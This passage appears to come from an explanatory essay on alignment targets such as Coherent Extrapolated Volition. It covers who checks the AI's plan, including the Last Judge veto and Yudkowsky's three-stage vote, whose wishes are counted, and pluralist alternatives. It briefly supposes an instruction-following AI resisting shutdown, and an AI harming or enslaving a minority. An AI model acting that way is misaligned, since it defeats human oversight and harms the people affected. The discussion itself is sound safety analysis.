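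Seth Herd, who commented on *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, thinks this effort is going into the wrong targets. He argues that developers are building AI that follows instructions, and that they would rather have it serve their own goals than everyone's. He would like more people to look for flaws in instruction-following first. For instance, an AI that always puts new instructions above old ones might resist being switched off, because it could not receive new instructions while off.

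Cederborg replies that an obedient AI doesn't settle the matter, because its owners may later use it to build one that acts for all humanity, which is the order in Yudkowsky's own plan. The owners might also have little time to think. If the five permanent members of the UN Security Council controlled the first AI, and a new political movement was about to take over one of the five governments, the others might launch whatever plan they had before they lost the chance. They also couldn't ask the obedient AI to choose a good rule for combining wishes, since it would first need a standard for what makes a rule good. Herd agreed that such targets deserve study, but the two still differed about which to study first.

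### Who checks the answer?

CEV could go wrong in ways nobody foresaw, so it would be useful for someone to look at the result before the AI acts on it. But a person who can look may be tempted to interfere. Suppose the ancient Greeks built CEV, looked at the future it had planned, and found no glorious deaths in battle. They might be horrified and change it. If they refused to look in order to avoid interfering, they might miss a mistake in their work that would lead the AI to turn the world into paperclips.

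Arbital suggests a compromise, a version of an idea often called the Last Judge. One person looks at the result and answers only "proceed" or "stop". If the answer is "stop", nothing else may reach the programmers, so they can't use what the judge saw to adjust the result in their own favour. To ensure this, the judge might sit in a room with explosives that go off if the answer is "stop".

A judge from ancient Greece could still say "stop" because of the missing battles. Another version therefore gives the veto to an extrapolated person, who would know more and have thought for longer. Cederborg objects that the programmers have to define extrapolation for the judge as well, so a mistake there could spoil both the plan and the judge. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the plan is disastrous, and the judge misses one disaster in ten. If the two failures are independent, the chance of disaster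 falls to 2%. If the same mistake makes the plan disastrous and prevents the judge from seeing it, the chance could remain at 20%. A judge is still worth having, but it doesn't make it safe to try a bad target.

A second check covers the possibility that most people are selfish at heart. Suppose 90% of extrapolated humanity would want to create artificial people, own them as slaves and hurt them. The other 10% are appalled, but they lose even in a parliament because the majority enjoys this power so much. If each person in the majority gains one point, each person in the minority would have to lose more than nine for their objection to win. If the people who built the AI are in the minority, they might wonder why they should hand over control. They couldn't justify it as fair to everyone, because it would be unfair to the slaves.

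Yudkowsky proposes three stages:

1. The AI works out the extrapolated wishes of everyone alive. It then works out the extrapolated wishes of those who contributed to the project, weighted by how much they contributed, and uses them only for a yes-or-no vote on the first result. If the vote is yes, the AI goes ahead.
2. If the vote is no, the AI extrapolates everyone again, but leaves out any part of a person that would ignore other people's wishes and welfare if it had unchecked power. The contributors vote on this result too, and if they approve, the AI goes ahead.
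3. If they reject it, the AI shuts down safely and people think again.

The contributors may reject a plan only if it is terrible, not if it is merely worse than they hoped. To prevent tactical voting, the AI removes any thought of what would happen after a "no". It also stops the people it is extrapolating from worrying about the check, so that they don't adjust their wishes to pass it.

Yudkowsky likes the second stage because it gives the AI's builders a reply to its critics. If someone complains that the AI has left out the part of them that would trample on others, the builders can reply that this part's own standards allow them to trample on it. Cederborg's fanatics would presumably lose their influence at this stage too, since people who want heretics in hell don't care about the heretics' welfare.

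But the fanatics lose only if the contributors vote against the first result. If a majority wanted to torment a minority and most of the contributors belonged to that majority, the result would pass, so a minority without supporters in the project would be no safer than before. The check also gives the builders a veto that nobody else has, and someone has to decide who counts as a contributor and how much each contribution was worth.

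### Whose wishes go in?

The artificial slaves never get a vote, because they don't exist when the AI works out what people want. Yudkowsky's extrapolation base contains all living humans and nobody else. Some people think it should be larger, and a few think it should be smaller.

His first reason for leaving out other mammals is that including them at the start could be a mistake that nobody can later undo. If people ought to care about mammals, extrapolated humanity will discover this and protect them anyway. His second reason is that extrapolated animals might want something dreadful. They might outvote the humans and choose to become emperors who rule over other suffering animals. His third reason is that people who love animals can use their own influence to protect them, and the programmers have no reason to give these people extra influence at others' expense.

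Yudkowsky notices that the first two reasons also imply that the builders should extrapolate only themselves. Including the rest of humanity could also be a mistake, since other people's extrapolated wishes might be dreadful too, and the builders' extrapolated selves could always decide to include everyone later. So he relies mainly on the third reason, together with a political one. People left out of the project can object to it or fight over it. Animals and intelligent aliens can't, and some of those aliens may have values as foreign to us as a parasitic wasp's.

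The dead can't protest being left out either. Yudkowsky mentions the mathematician I. J. Good, who contributed to the field, and the physicist Leo Szilard, who "won't rise from the grave and rebuke us". The extrapolated people can still include Szilard if most of them think it would be right.

Yudkowsky includes small children and tribes who have never heard of AI in the base, the group whose wishes the AI extrapolates, even though they can't protest. He says that ignoring powerless people who are alive seems nastier than ignoring the dead, that they will live in the future the AI creates, and that their relatives might take offence. The first two reasons also apply quite well to pigs. If the purpose of the base is to prevent fights, children belong in it only for their relatives' sake. Pigs have a strong claim to be included if the purpose is to protect those whom the AI will affect.

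People who want to include every being that can feel compare leaving out animals to extrapolating only men's wishes. An AI that did the latter would consider women's interests only as far as men, on reflection, cared about them. Few women would accept that, even if assured that thoughtful men would care a great deal. Animals would depend on humans in the same way under CEV, and factory farming gives less reason to trust that humans would care enough about them. The stakes could be far higher in future, since people might spread wild animals to other planets or run simulations full of suffering minds.

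If the AI had to satisfy everyone who would exist after it acted, it could create trillions of simple digital minds with easy wishes and satisfy those. One way to prevent this is to count only the beings who exist at the time, and add others as they come into existence. The beings already counted would then have good reason not to let the AI create so many new minds. But a majority might welcome new minds that agreed with it, so the AI would also need rules about who may create beings whose wishes count.

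Yudkowsky defends "everyone now alive" as a Schelling point, an option that people can settle on without negotiating because it stands out. A commenter on Arbital doubts that it stands out enough. Alice might want equal weight for everyone alive, and Bob for every creature that an AI could extrapolate. Carol, who is rich, might want weight to depend on people's present influence. Dennis might include all humans who have ever lived, and Evelyn, who has many children, might include future generations. The commenter adds that equal weight greatly reduces the influence of the researchers, investors and regulators on whom the project depends. If the purpose is to prevent a fight, giving each person just enough influence that they don't want to start one would make more sense, but it would favour the strong, which is odd for a proposal meant to treat people considerately.

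### Doing without a combined will

Some people conclude that AI shouldn't aim at a combined will at all. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt*, reject what they call the axiom of rational convergence, the idea that rational people would agree on a single ethics if they talked for long enough in ideal conditions. They expect disagreement to last and want AI systems to behave appropriately for each setting. For example, a joke that suits a comedy club could be wrong at a funeral, and nobody has to decide which audience is right about humour. Communities would adapt AI systems to their own changing norms, and no single body would control all the systems.

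This avoids the need for eight billion people to agree, but each community still has to decide what is appropriate. If 51 people in a village of 100 want their AI to make life unpleasant for the other 49, local control doesn't help the minority unless they can leave or appeal to someone outside.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* objects to an earlier step, defining people's values as preferences, which AI researchers took over from theories of rational choice. Its alternative, standards that suit an AI's social role, gives a quick answer in Dave's case. It isn't a housekeeping robot's job to change its owner's habits, however many neighbours ask it to, just as it isn't a plumber's job to change a customer's. Such standards can protect an individual without anyone having to measure how strongly people feel. They are harder to write for an AI that can remake the world, because nobody has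 held that role before. The people negotiating that AI's standards would also need a fallback in case they failed to agree, and the choice of fallback could give the most ruthless negotiators an advantage, as it did in the parliament.

A 2026 position paper proposes a floor of accuracy, competence, honesty and predictable rules, which requires much less agreement. Almost anyone could accept this floor because it suits almost any goal, but for the same reason it protects nobody from a hostile majority. An AI could meet all four standards while tormenting 49% of the population. People would at least know what the AI was going to do, which might give the 49% time to stop it.

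*Positive Alignment*, also from 2026, proposes improving present systems instead of looking for a single endpoint. Their users can complain about a bad assistant, switch to another, or vote for a government that will regulate it. The fanatics, the solid majority and Bob would all have much less power, because nobody would be offering them control of everything at once. This holds only as long as no AI becomes too powerful for people to replace.
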